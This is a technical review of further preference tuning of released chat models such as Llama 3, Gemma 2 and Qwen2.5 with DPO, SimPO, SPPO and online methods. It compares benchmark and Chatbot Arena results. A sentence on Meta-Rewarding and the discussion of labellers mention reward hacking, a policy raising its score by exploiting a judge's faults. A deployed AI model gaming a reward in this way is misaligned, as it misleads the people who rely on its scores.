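*Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* reports an Arena-Hard score of 33.9% for its DPO version of Llama 3, close to the original 35.2%, but 27.7% for its SimPO version, compared with the original 36.5%. The paper attributes its differences from the original scores to the version of GPT used as judge. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the change of judge would have to lower the SimPO model's score by about 9 points and the DPO model's by only about 1. A difference in the SimPO training run seems more likely.

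### Other judges

The size of the gain can depend considerably on the judge, so a reported gain is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used. Li and Xu used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a judge alongside GPT-4 Turbo. On AlpacaEval 2, the released Llama 3 model scored 45.8% under the Llama judge and the SimPO version scored 60.8%, a gain of 15 points, compared with 26 under GPT-4 Turbo. On Arena-Hard, the gain was larger under the Llama judge, at 26 points (from 40.8% to 66.6%), compared with the 14 points Meng and colleagues measured with GPT-4 Turbo. The further-tuned model scored higher under both judges on both benchmarks.

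In another recent check, all eight preference-tuned models scored lower on Arena-Hard than the supervised Llama 3 model they were trained from. The supervised model scored 26.4%, compared with 20.1% after SimPO and 16.3% after DPO. Meng and colleagues had trained the preference-tuned models, and Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested them in *LSC-DPO* with GPT-4.1 as the judge. OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 Turbo version that judged the original Arena-Hard, so nobody can now repeat that test exactly.

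These were first rounds of preference tuning, so the result bears only indirectly on a further pass. Under the original judge, the supervised model scored 3.3% and the SimPO model 23.4%. It is hard to see why a new judge would raise the supervised model's score eightfold and leave the SimPO model's about the same. Something else may have changed, such as the prompt format or the checkpoint, and Qu and colleagues caution against comparing the old and new results directly. Until someone runs the same check on the instruct models, the result is a reason for caution about Arena-Hard but not strong evidence against the gains.

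### Newer starting models

The gains are not limited to the three models in the SimPO study. *Pre-DPO* (2025) applied almost the same recipe to two slightly later models, with six responses per prompt, ArmoRM's labels and a separate search for good settings:

| Model | Benchmark | Released model | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 19.0% | 36.3% | 33.8% |
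| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 18.5% | 30.6% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 31.2% | 52.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 55.9% | 62.9% | 62.4% |

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are again large, at 15 to 21 points, but SimPO no longer has an advantage. *Pre-DPO* suggests that SimPO's length normalisation has less to correct because the two responses in an on-policy pair tend to be similar in length. That does not explain why SimPO still led on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, where the pairs were also on-policy. On present evidence, neither loss is reliably better for a further pass.

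Training on the same pairs more than once has had mixed results. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 36.3% after one pass of DPO and 35.2% after two. Zhao and colleagues raised DPO's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.0% to 43.7% with three passes and retuned settings. SimPO's score rose only from 48.0% to 48.4%.

There is less evidence on later or larger models. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct further with reinforcement learning rather than a single offline pass. Frick and colleagues evaluated their versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mainly by human votes, which a later section covers.

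Comparable tests are hard to find for Gemma 3 or for the released instruct versions of OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's fully open model family. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that DPO raised OLMo 2 7B's average over a set of benchmarks from 45.0 to between 45.8 and 50.0, depending on the dataset, but those runs started from the supervised checkpoint rather than the released instruct model. All the instruct models with published single-pass results here date from 2023 or 2024, so it is unclear how much the recipe would add to a current model.

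### Does the pass only make up for light training?

A sceptic could argue that the original developers stopped training too early. If so, any competent further training would achieve the remaining gain, and we could infer little from the results about the value of a second round for a model that had already been thoroughly tuned.

The small size of the pass supports this objection somewhat. According to Li and Xu, the Llama 3 dataset has about 60,000 training pairs, which makes fewer than 500 updates in batches of 128. Qu and colleagues finished runs of a similar size in under two hours on four H200 GPUs. If so little training can raise a win rate by 20 points, the released model must have been well below the highest score it could reach on that benchmark. Llama 3's score was also still rising at the highest learning rate tested, which suggests the same.

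But the gains do not clearly follow the amount of earlier tuning. With PairRM's labels and SimPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained more than Mistral-7B-Instruct, although Mistral would be expected to gain the most if light earlier training were the main cause, since it is the model least certain to have had any preference training. Gemma-2-9B-it still gained 21.3 points with ArmoRM's labels, even though its developer had already tuned it with a much larger reward model. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in ability and in how closely their style already matched what the judge scores highly.

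A stronger version of the objection is that developers stop early on purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its own models, found that performance on different kinds of task peaks after different amounts of preference training. The model's AlpacaEval score rose until about 75,000–100,000 preference pairs, after which more data either did not help or did harm. The team also limited response length during DPO, even though this lowered benchmark scores at that stage, because the model did better after the subsequent reinforcement learning.

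A released model is therefore a compromise between many aims, so an outside group that tunes only for chat benchmarks can beat it on those benchmarks without having found anything the developer missed. AlpacaEval 2 scores would rise in the same way if the developer had just stopped training too early. In that case the model's other abilities should hold steady under further tuning, whereas they should suffer if the developer was balancing one aim against another. In the SimPO study, which explanation fits seems to depend on the model, since Llama 3 lost accuracy in mathematics at the highest learning rate and Gemma 2 did not.

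Newer models would make a stricter test. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI trained the instruct versions with DPO before release, sampling pairs of responses from the model throughout training and ranking them with a reward model. A further pass with reward-model labels would largely repeat that step. If it still added 15 or 20 points, light training would be a poor explanation for the gains. If it added almost nothing, the gains on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 would look more like a result of how developers tuned their models in 2024.

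OLMo 2 would allow a more direct test, because the decoding-time method from the second section needs a supervised checkpoint and OLMo 2's is public. Researchers could use that method to strengthen the effect of the developer's own preference training, then check whether the score rises as much as it does after a further pass on ArmoRM's labels.

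## Do repeated or online rounds add more?

Sampling new responses during training can roughly double the gain from one further pass. In the clearest comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 26 points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 when all its training responses came from the released model, and 56 points when they came from the model as it was being trained. Methods that resample only two or three times gain much less after the first round, and some then get worse.

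### From offline to online training

The single passes in the previous section were offline. The researchers sampled and labelled every response before the first weight update, so by the end of training the model was learning from answers it might no longer give. To keep the data current, researchers can periodically replace the model that writes the responses with a copy of the latest policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes all the options with a single parameter, *s*, the number of weight updates between replacements.

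In offline training, *s* is infinite because the sampling model is never replaced. Iterative DPO usually has two or three rounds, so *s* is in the hundreds. Dong and colleagues, for example, ran three rounds with 20,000 new prompts in each. Semi-online training replaces the sampling model every few updates, and fully online training (*s* = 1) replaces it before every update.

Small values of *s* require an automatic labeller, since people cannot judge a new batch of responses before every update. They also slow training, because the sampling model must wait for the newest weights. With *s* = 10, the model can generate the responses for the next ten updates in parallel.

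### Resampling every few updates

Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored the responses with Athene-RM-8B, one of the more accurate reward models in PPE's vote test. For DPO, they paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Training lasted up to 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, so it went through the prompts up to 48 times.

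They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no critic model. The policy writes a group of *N* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and each response gets an "advantage", its score minus the group's average:

$$A(y_i)=r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r(x,y_j)$$

Training makes the tokens in a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so the advantages are −2, −1, 0 and 3. DPO would use only the first and last responses, and only the fact that the last scored higher.

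| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 27.3% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 81.6% | 61.1% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 5 | 78.7% | 58.5% | 60.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO, *s* = 1 | 83.1% | 62.8% | 60.1% | 50.4% |
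| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

The published table lists 21.3% and 60.1% as the AlpacaEval 2 win rates of the released and online models under GPT-4o, but two of its column headings seem to be swapped. The error ranges beside those figures have the form that Lanchantin and colleagues use for Arena-Hard, and another of their tables gives 32.0% and 62.8% for GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2. The table above assumes the headings were swapped. Either way, the online model is more than 20 points ahead of the offline one.

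The offline run is a reasonable baseline, since its gain of 26 points under GPT-4 Turbo is near the top of the range for single passes. But it trained repeatedly on the same 1,000 prompts, whereas the SimPO study made one pass over about 60,000. Outdated responses probably do more harm during long training on repeated prompts, so online training may add less when prompts are plentiful.

The gain from offline DPO depends more on the judge than the further gain from online resampling does. With GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 7 points, but moving from offline to online still added 23, compared with 30 under GPT-4 Turbo.

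The exact interval made little difference on AlpacaEval 2, where *s* = 10 scored higher than *s* = 5 and almost as high as *s* = 1. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, *s* = 10 was 7 points behind *s* = 1, so an interval of ten updates may sometimes be too long. Lanchantin and colleagues found *s* = 100 too unstable to use with these settings. Online DPO beat GRPO in three of the four columns and lost in the fourth, and the researchers regard the two methods as comparable.

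### How they chose the checkpoints

For each run, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint whose answers to about 470 held-out prompts had the highest length-adjusted score from Athene-RM-8B, rather than the last checkpoint. The adjustment matters because responses grew longer during online and semi-online training, which they attribute to the reward model's preference for length. They had removed prompts that overlap with AlpacaEval 2, so they did not select checkpoints using the benchmark's own questions.

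The same reward model was used to label the training data and select the checkpoint. If it rewards a fault other than length, such as confident errors, the selected checkpoint could have more of that fault. A second reward model with a different base model would be a better check.

A comparison with a larger model also suggests that the gains are partly specific to the benchmark. With GPT-4o as the judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 43.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 19 points below the online 8B model. On Arena-Hard, whose prompts are more technical, the 70B model led by 56.4% to 50.4%.

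### Why fresh responses help

The reference model stayed fixed at the released model in these runs, with β at 0.01. As the second section explains, repeated rounds with the same reference and β share one optimum in the ideal case. In that case, the online gain cannot come from the penalty weakening over successive rounds, as it does when the reference changes between rounds.

The offline run may have fallen short of that optimum because its data did not cover the responses the policy had begun to give. For instance, if training makes the model start every answer with a long preamble, the model cannot learn to stop from an offline dataset with few such answers. Alternatively, online training may have gone past the optimum, which DPO allows because its labels record which response won but not by how much. Measuring the KL divergence between each final model and the released one would help to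 distinguish these explanations.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) argues that fresh samples explain only part of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO. The researchers trained a "gold" reward model to stand in for true human preference and used it to label a dataset of response pairs. They trained offline DPO directly on these pairs. For iterative DPO, they first fitted a separate preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label new responses in each of three rounds. The preference model cannot contain more information about preferences than the pairs it was trained on, so any advantage must come from how iterative DPO uses that information.

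Starting from a supervised version of Pythia-2.8B, they measured the average of two win rates, one against the starting model's answers and one against the dataset's preferred answers:

| Method | Average win rate | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 1.22 |
| Offline DPO with soft labels from the preference model | 68.0% | 1.39 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 0.16 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 1.20 |
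| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 1.71 |

The second row is the paper's proposed method, which samples no new responses. It trains the policy to match both the original labels and the preference model's probabilities, such as 70% for one response and 30% for the other. This closed half of the win-rate gap between offline and three-round DPO, and about a third of the gold-reward gap. Fresh responses may account for much of the remaining gap, although three-round DPO also differs from the proposed method in other ways.

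The separate preference model seems to help because it generalises better. When Zhang and colleagues sampled up to 16 responses per prompt, the preference model identified the best and worst more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward did. When they flipped labels at random, a DPO policy could memorise them completely, while the separate model stayed at chance. These results support Dong and colleagues' conjecture that reward models generalise better than policies, at least for models of this size.

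Besides making better use of old information, a reward model used in a further pass can add new information, because it has usually been trained on comparisons that the instruct model's developer did not use.

### Larger models and different reward models

Online training also improves a larger model, though how much depends strongly on the reward model. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average score of the *other* responses in a group from each response's score. The result equals GRPO's advantage, as defined above, multiplied by *N*/(*N* − 1), so the two algorithms give nearly the same training signal. They chose RLOO because it had substantially outperformed PPO and DPO in their earlier work with similar data.

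They used three reward models, their English and multilingual ones and an earlier NVIDIA model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward:

| Reward model | Its accuracy on RM-Bench | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | – | 62.4% | 8.29 | 52.5 |
| English | 79.9% | 87.0% | 9.24 | 60.0 |
| Nemotron | 70.7% | 80.7% | 9.04 | 58.9 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.8% | 8.81 | 55.5 |

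WildBench consists of 1,024 varied tasks from real users. MT-Bench scores also rose here, by up to 0.95 points, but they hardly changed in the offline SimPO runs.

The multilingual reward model had the highest accuracy on RM-Bench but produced the smallest gains. One reason may be that it is the least affected by length and formatting, and Arena-Hard does not correct for either. Each run also used the prompts from its own reward model's training data, so the multilingual run trained on prompts in languages such as Chinese and Korean, while the benchmarks are largely in English. The 17-point difference on Arena-Hard therefore cannot be attributed to the reward models alone. Training with all three reward models on the same prompts would separate the two causes.

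An earlier case is Athene-70B, which the company Nexusflow made by applying RLHF to Llama-3-70B-Instruct. According to the model card, Nexusflow's *Llama3-Athene-70B* (2024), the Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6% to 77.8%. The result shows that a large released model could still improve on this benchmark, but not which kind of training produced the gain, because the card does not describe the labels or the algorithm.

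### How much each round adds

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) is one of the best-documented multi-round methods. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives it from this update:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big)$$

*P*(*y* ≻ π_t | *x*) is the probability that response *y* beats a response from the current policy π_t, and η sets the step size. The formula has the same form as the exact update in the second section, with the win rate as the reward and 1/η as the penalty strength. But the reward changes between rounds. A response that beats the first model 80% of the time may beat an improved model only half the time. The update then no longer favours it over an average response.

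In practice, the policy samples several responses per prompt, and PairRM estimates each response's win rate *P* against the others. Training then moves the log ratio of new to old probability towards η(*P* − ½), so a response that wins half of its comparisons keeps its probability. The average of the policies from all rounds provably approaches an equilibrium that no other policy beats more than half of the time. The proof assumes many small steps, whereas experiments typically run three rounds and keep one of the resulting models.

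Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, report scores after each round for SPPO and for iterative versions of DPO and IPO. All the runs used PairRM's labels and gave each round a different third of UltraFeedback's prompts. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as judge:

| Method and starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
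| SPPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% |
| SPPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Iterative DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Iterative IPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |

SPPO made more than half of its total gain in the first round on both models. Iterative DPO's score was flat in the second round and fell in the third, while IPO's fell from the second round on. IPO's answers also grew from about 1,700 to 2,760 characters, so part of its decline may come from the correction for length.

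Scores on other benchmarks stopped improving sooner. For Llama 3, SPPO's Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0% after the first round to 30.1% and then 29.8% after the next two, and its MT-Bench grade fell from 8.01 to 7.93. *S-SPPO* calls the Arena-Hard result a severe collapse, but the drop of 1.2 points is within the usual sampling error of about 2 points. The result is better evidence that the later rounds added nothing on those prompts than that they did harm.

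Resampling twice over three rounds of SPPO gave no visible advantage over one well-tuned offline pass of SimPO with PairRM labels. Both experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used the same prompt source and sampled five responses per prompt. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, SPPO raised the model from 28.3% to 44.8% in three rounds, while SimPO raised it from 26.0% to 44.7% in one. The comparison is inexact because the two methods use different losses. Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online runs had much larger gains, possibly because they replaced the sampling model up to 150 or 300 times and used a different labeller.

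Dong and colleagues report only final scores for their three rounds. Their supervised Llama 3 8B model scored 10.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Offline DPO raised this to 22.5%, and three rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 37.2%. When they repeated the iterative procedure with another reward model, UltraRM-13B, the score was only 20.7%. Without a good labeller, the extra rounds brought no advantage over offline DPO. With the original reward model, penalising length when ranking the responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.2% to 41.9% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 29.1% to 22.1%.

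Another version of the model scored higher, with 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7% on Arena-Hard. But it did much worse on academic tests, so the researchers released a less extreme version after people had compared answers to some randomly chosen prompts.

### When the model is its own judge

A frozen labeller might make later rounds less useful, because it does not improve along with the policy. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a single model to write answers and label them. Supervised fine-tuning first taught Llama 2 70B to follow instructions and to grade answers on a five-point scale. In each of two DPO rounds, the model wrote four answers to every prompt and graded each one three times. It was then trained to prefer the answer with the highest average grade to the one with the lowest.

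The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 15.4% after the first DPO round and 20.4% after the second. The second gain was nearly as large as the first, and the model's judgments also agreed more closely with held-out human rankings. But average answer length rose from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, according to *S-SPPO*, and these win rates are not corrected for length. The method did not improve mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues expect its benefits to level off eventually. They started from a pretrained model, so both rounds were early preference training rather than further training of an RLHF-tuned model.

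Results from models that had already been through DPO are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues used DPO's implicit reward to label each policy's own responses, and found that the length-controlled win rate fell in the third round. The same happened when they prompted a DPO-tuned Llama 3 8B model to grade its own answers, with win rates of 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9% over the three rounds. They point out that the third round was the fourth if the DPO training before the experiment is counted. They reused the same prompts in every round and suspect that new ones would have reduced the drop.

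Later work tried to improve the judge directly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own judgements and learns from the better ones. Its developers argue that a fixed judge stops providing useful feedback and encourages reward hacking, where the policy raises its score by exploiting the judge's faults.

### Whether to replace the reference model

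Multi-round methods can keep the original model as the reference or replace it after each round. Dong and colleagues kept it, so the penalty always applied to the total distance from the original model. SPPO replaces it, so each round can move the policy a similar distance again, and errors from one round carry into the next round's reference.

Fu and Xue tested this with different amounts of label noise. They ran iterative DPO with a moving reference, and also tried a reference made by averaging the weights of all the models so far, with the share of each one learned from the preference data. The figures are win rates over the supervised starting model, with GPT-4.1-nano as judge:

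| Labels flipped at random | Moving reference, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Averaged reference, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

Without flipped labels, the model was still improving in the third round, so the decline with 10% of labels flipped seems to come from the noise and not just from the number of rounds. Averaging helped most when the labels were fairly accurate. It could do little when 50% were flipped, because the labels then carried no information.

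An averaged reference keeps some weight on the earlier models, much like the partly fixed references in the second section. Fu and Xue did not include a run with a completely fixed reference, so it is unclear whether averaging is better than that. A loss that corrects for label flips also reached 65.9% at the 10% noise level, which suggests that handling the noise directly solves much of the problem.

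Keeping the reference fixed can be riskier than updating it. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same Llama model on maths problems, a fixed reference made answers more likely to shrink until they were too short to be useful. Updating the reference along with the sampling model made training more stable. The model's shorter maths answers were more often correct at first, and training could exaggerate that pattern. In instruction following, answers tended to get longer instead.

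### Overconfident and corrupted labels

*S-SPPO* traces part of SPPO's instability to its labeller, PairRM, which often gives one response a very high chance of winning even when the two mean almost the same thing. SPPO treats that probability as an exact target, so a trivial difference can cause a large update.

The proposed remedy measures the similarity *S* of the two responses with a separate text-embedding model and moves the target towards 50%:

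$$P_{\text{new}}=\tfrac12+(1-S)\big(P-\tfrac12\big)$$

If PairRM gives a response a 95% chance of winning and the similarity between the two responses is 0.9, the new target is 54.5%. A second term in the loss keeps the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the full method raised Llama 3's third-round win rate from 44.8% to 47.5%, and correcting the targets alone raised it to 46.2%. The Arena-Hard score rose slightly from round to round instead of falling, and ended at 31.5% compared with SPPO's 29.8%. These gains are modest, and the Arena-Hard difference is within the range of likely sampling error.

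Zhang and colleagues found a much larger failure when they flipped 45% of the labels in the original dataset before fitting the preference model. Offline DPO still slightly beat the starting model, with a win rate of 52%, but iterative DPO's win rates were 24%, 19% and 17% in its three rounds. Although the flips were random, a preference model fitted to them repeats its own mistakes, and each round trains the policy on more of them. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO improved in every round and ended ahead of offline DPO.

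### Why developers collected new human labels

According to Dong and colleagues, the developers of early Claude models and of Llama 2 instead ran repeated rounds by having people compare responses from intermediate versions of the model and adding those comparisons to the training data. Meta continued this practice with Llama 3.1 (see the first section).

The main reason was that a reward model becomes unreliable as the policy's responses drift away from the ones the reward model was trained on (see the second section). Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early work on Claude, where responses became, on average, more than *e*²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as probable under the trained model as under the starting one. For a 300-token answer, that makes each token only about 9% more probable on average, but the starting model would almost never write that exact answer.

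Developers wanted response pairs that differed enough to be informative. Anthropic compared responses from checkpoints at different stages of training, and Meta varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2.

A public reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. Even Wang and colleagues' reward models, which learned from human choices, were trained on answers from 17 other models and none from the Llama model they were later used to train. None of the multi-round experiments above compares new human labels with a frozen reward model's labels on the same responses, so they do not show how much of the flattening new human labels would prevent. A later section covers indirect evidence from simulations that retrain the reward model between rounds.

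Mistral AI used a reward model to rank new pairs of responses throughout the DPO stage of Ministral 3. NVIDIA's *Build More Accurate and Efficient AI Agents* describes several stages after supervised fine-tuning for Llama Nemotron Super v1.5. Preference optimisation with reward models improves chat, DPO improves the use of software tools, and reinforcement learning with automatic checkers improves maths, science and instruction following. Because each stage trains a different ability, the gains need not shrink as they do over repeated rounds with one reward model.

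## Do people prefer the further-tuned models?

People prefer some further-tuned models to the originals, but by a much smaller margin than automatic benchmarks suggest. The clearest evidence is a blind vote from September 2024 on nine further-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best version would win about 55% of comparisons with the original, and four of the nine did no better.

### A vote on nine labellers

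Frick and colleagues ran this vote on the nine models from the third section, each trained on a different reward model's labels. They wanted to know whether PPE's tests of reward models predict how well the reward models work as labellers. Each DPO run used a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 64 pairs, so one pass through the 8,000 pairs takes only 125 updates.

They then put the nine trained models and three released Llama models on Chatbot Arena for six days. Voters compared these twelve models only with each other. An estimated 6,120 people cast the 12,190 votes, and at least half voted just once. The paper gives the same number of people for its separate set of 16,038 votes, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

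| Model | Arena score | 95% interval | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as released | 1228 | 1218–1238 | 1229 |
| Trained on Athene-RM-70B's labels | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1209 |
| Trained on Athene-RM-8B's labels | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 1203 |
| Trained on InternLM2-7B-Reward's labels | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 1201 |
| Trained on Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B's labels | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 1197 |
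| Trained on ArmoRM's labels | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 1185 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as released** | **1178** | **1168–1187** | **1177** |
| Trained on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's labels | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 1171 |
| Trained on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's labels | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| Trained on InternLM2-20B-Reward's labels | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| Trained on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's labels | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 1170 |
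| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as released | 1152 | 1143–1162 | 1152 |

The last column uses style control, a correction that LMSYS (2024) introduced for the influence of answer length, headers, bold text and lists.

Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so two models need to differ by roughly 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The models trained on labels from four of the labellers gained more than that, scoring 22 to 38 points above the released 8B model. The model trained on ArmoRM's labels gained only 11 points, which could be due to chance. If that gain is real, voters would prefer this model to the released one 51.6% of the time. Confirming it would take about 3,800 votes between the two models, and each pair in this experiment had about 190.

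Training on labels from the last four labellers left the model 2 to 6 points below where it started, well within the error. These runs serve as controls. They differed from the successful runs only in their labels, so the gain with voters depends on the labels and does not come from a further pass alone.

A researcher could easily pick a reward model whose labels bring no improvement. Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, but the average gain across them was only 12 points, equivalent to a win rate of 52%.

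Quoting the best of nine results exaggerates the benefit a little, because chance probably raised the top score. Correcting for this would lower that score by only about 2 points, because the nine scores have a standard deviation of 17 points, far more than sampling error would produce. More importantly, the researchers trained only one model with each labeller's labels, so nobody knows how much the scores would change if training were repeated with a different random seed.

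### How large is a gain of 38 points?

Under the Elo formula, a lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The 38-point gain from Athene-RM-70B's labels means that voters would prefer the further-tuned 8B model to the released one 55.4% of the time. The gain closes about three-quarters of the 50-point gap between the released 8B and 70B models, but these voters would prefer the released 70B model to the released 8B one only 57% of the time. Either the two released models answer most of the voters' questions about equally well, or voters often cannot tell which answer is better.

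The gain is also larger than the 26 points between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That comparison is less exact because the older model ran at a temperature of 0.7 and all the others at 0.2.

A 55% win rate can result from different kinds of improvement. The further-tuned model might be clearly better on one question in ten and no different on the rest, in which case users who ask that kind of question would notice. Or it might be slightly better on every question, so that a small majority of voters prefer it each time. Users might not notice an improvement that small. Repeated votes on the same pairs of answers could distinguish these cases, but each vote on Chatbot Arena normally concerns a new question.

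Better formatting and longer answers explain only a small part of the gain. With style control, which adjusts for both, training on Athene-RM-70B's labels still added 32 points, and the other three clear gains shrank by 2 to 5 points. Style control covers only features that are easy to count, so a friendlier or more confident tone would still contribute to the remaining gain.

### What predicted a good labeller?

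A labeller's accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of the trained model's Arena score. Calculated from the published figures for the nine labellers, the correlation is about 0.71, compared with about 0.60 for accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones. Of the tests with checkable answers, maths was the best predictor.

Frick and colleagues split the votes into six categories, including coding, maths and pairs of similar answers, put the reward models' accuracies on a common scale, and compared ways of combining them. Predictions improved when they gave most weight to the categories where a reward model scored lowest, which raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training, so a good average does not compensate for it.

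RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes, so they did not help to choose among the nine labellers. The researchers had selected these labellers partly for their high scores, and within such a narrow group the remaining differences in score may have little to do with quality. RewardBench might still separate good reward models from poor ones.

A reward model's accuracy at ranking whole language models was also a poor predictor of how much its labels would help. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B reproduced the voters' ranking of 20 models almost perfectly (see the fourth section), but its labels brought no gain. The reward model's size did not predict the gain either. Labels from the 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2-Reward produced a model 31 points better than labels from the 20-billion version did, and the model tuned with labels from the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward,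 came last.

Some results do not fit the general pattern. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B matched only 59.1% of the human votes, slightly fewer than the rule that always picks the longer answer, yet training on its labels added 22 points. It did much better on questions with checkable answers, where it had the second-highest accuracy of the nine. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B matched 62.4% of the votes, but training on its labels added nothing.

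With only nine labellers, all these correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, so the best one probably ranked first partly by chance. A researcher choosing a labeller could reasonably start with accuracy on human votes and check for weak categories, but would still need to test the trained model.

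### How far does the experiment generalise?

Frick and colleagues point out that they tested one starting model with one offline algorithm, DPO. Online reinforcement learning gives the policy more chances to exploit a labeller's faults, so it may need reward models with different strengths. Cost limited them to nine labellers.

The gains could also have been larger than they would be elsewhere because seven-eighths of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena and so resembled the questions that voters later asked. A company that trained a model on Arena prompts and then used it for customer support might see a smaller improvement.

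The two most successful labellers, the Athene reward models, are also connected to the experimenters. Nexusflow made both models, and its *Athene-Llama3-70B* lists four of the PPE paper's authors among the people behind the Athene chat model. Voters could not have known which labeller was behind an answer, so this connection cannot have biased the votes directly. But people who have worked on both a reward model and a training procedure may have learned, even without trying to, which settings suit the reward model. A repeat by another group would show whether this affected the results.

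### Further-tuned models on the public leaderboard

More evidence of human preferences comes from models that developers entered on Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard. Meng and colleagues report that their SimPO version of Gemma-2-9B-it had reached 25th place by 16 September 2024, while the original was 36th. The SimPO version also ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. ArmoRM labelled its training pairs, so training on this reward model's labels can produce a model that ranks above its starting point, even though the gain from doing so in the PPE experiment was too small to confirm.

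The difference in score between a further-tuned model and its starting model is a better measure of improvement than rank, which depends on which other models are on the list. The same SimPO model was joint 69th in an April 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face but 185th in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2026), because newer models had overtaken it.

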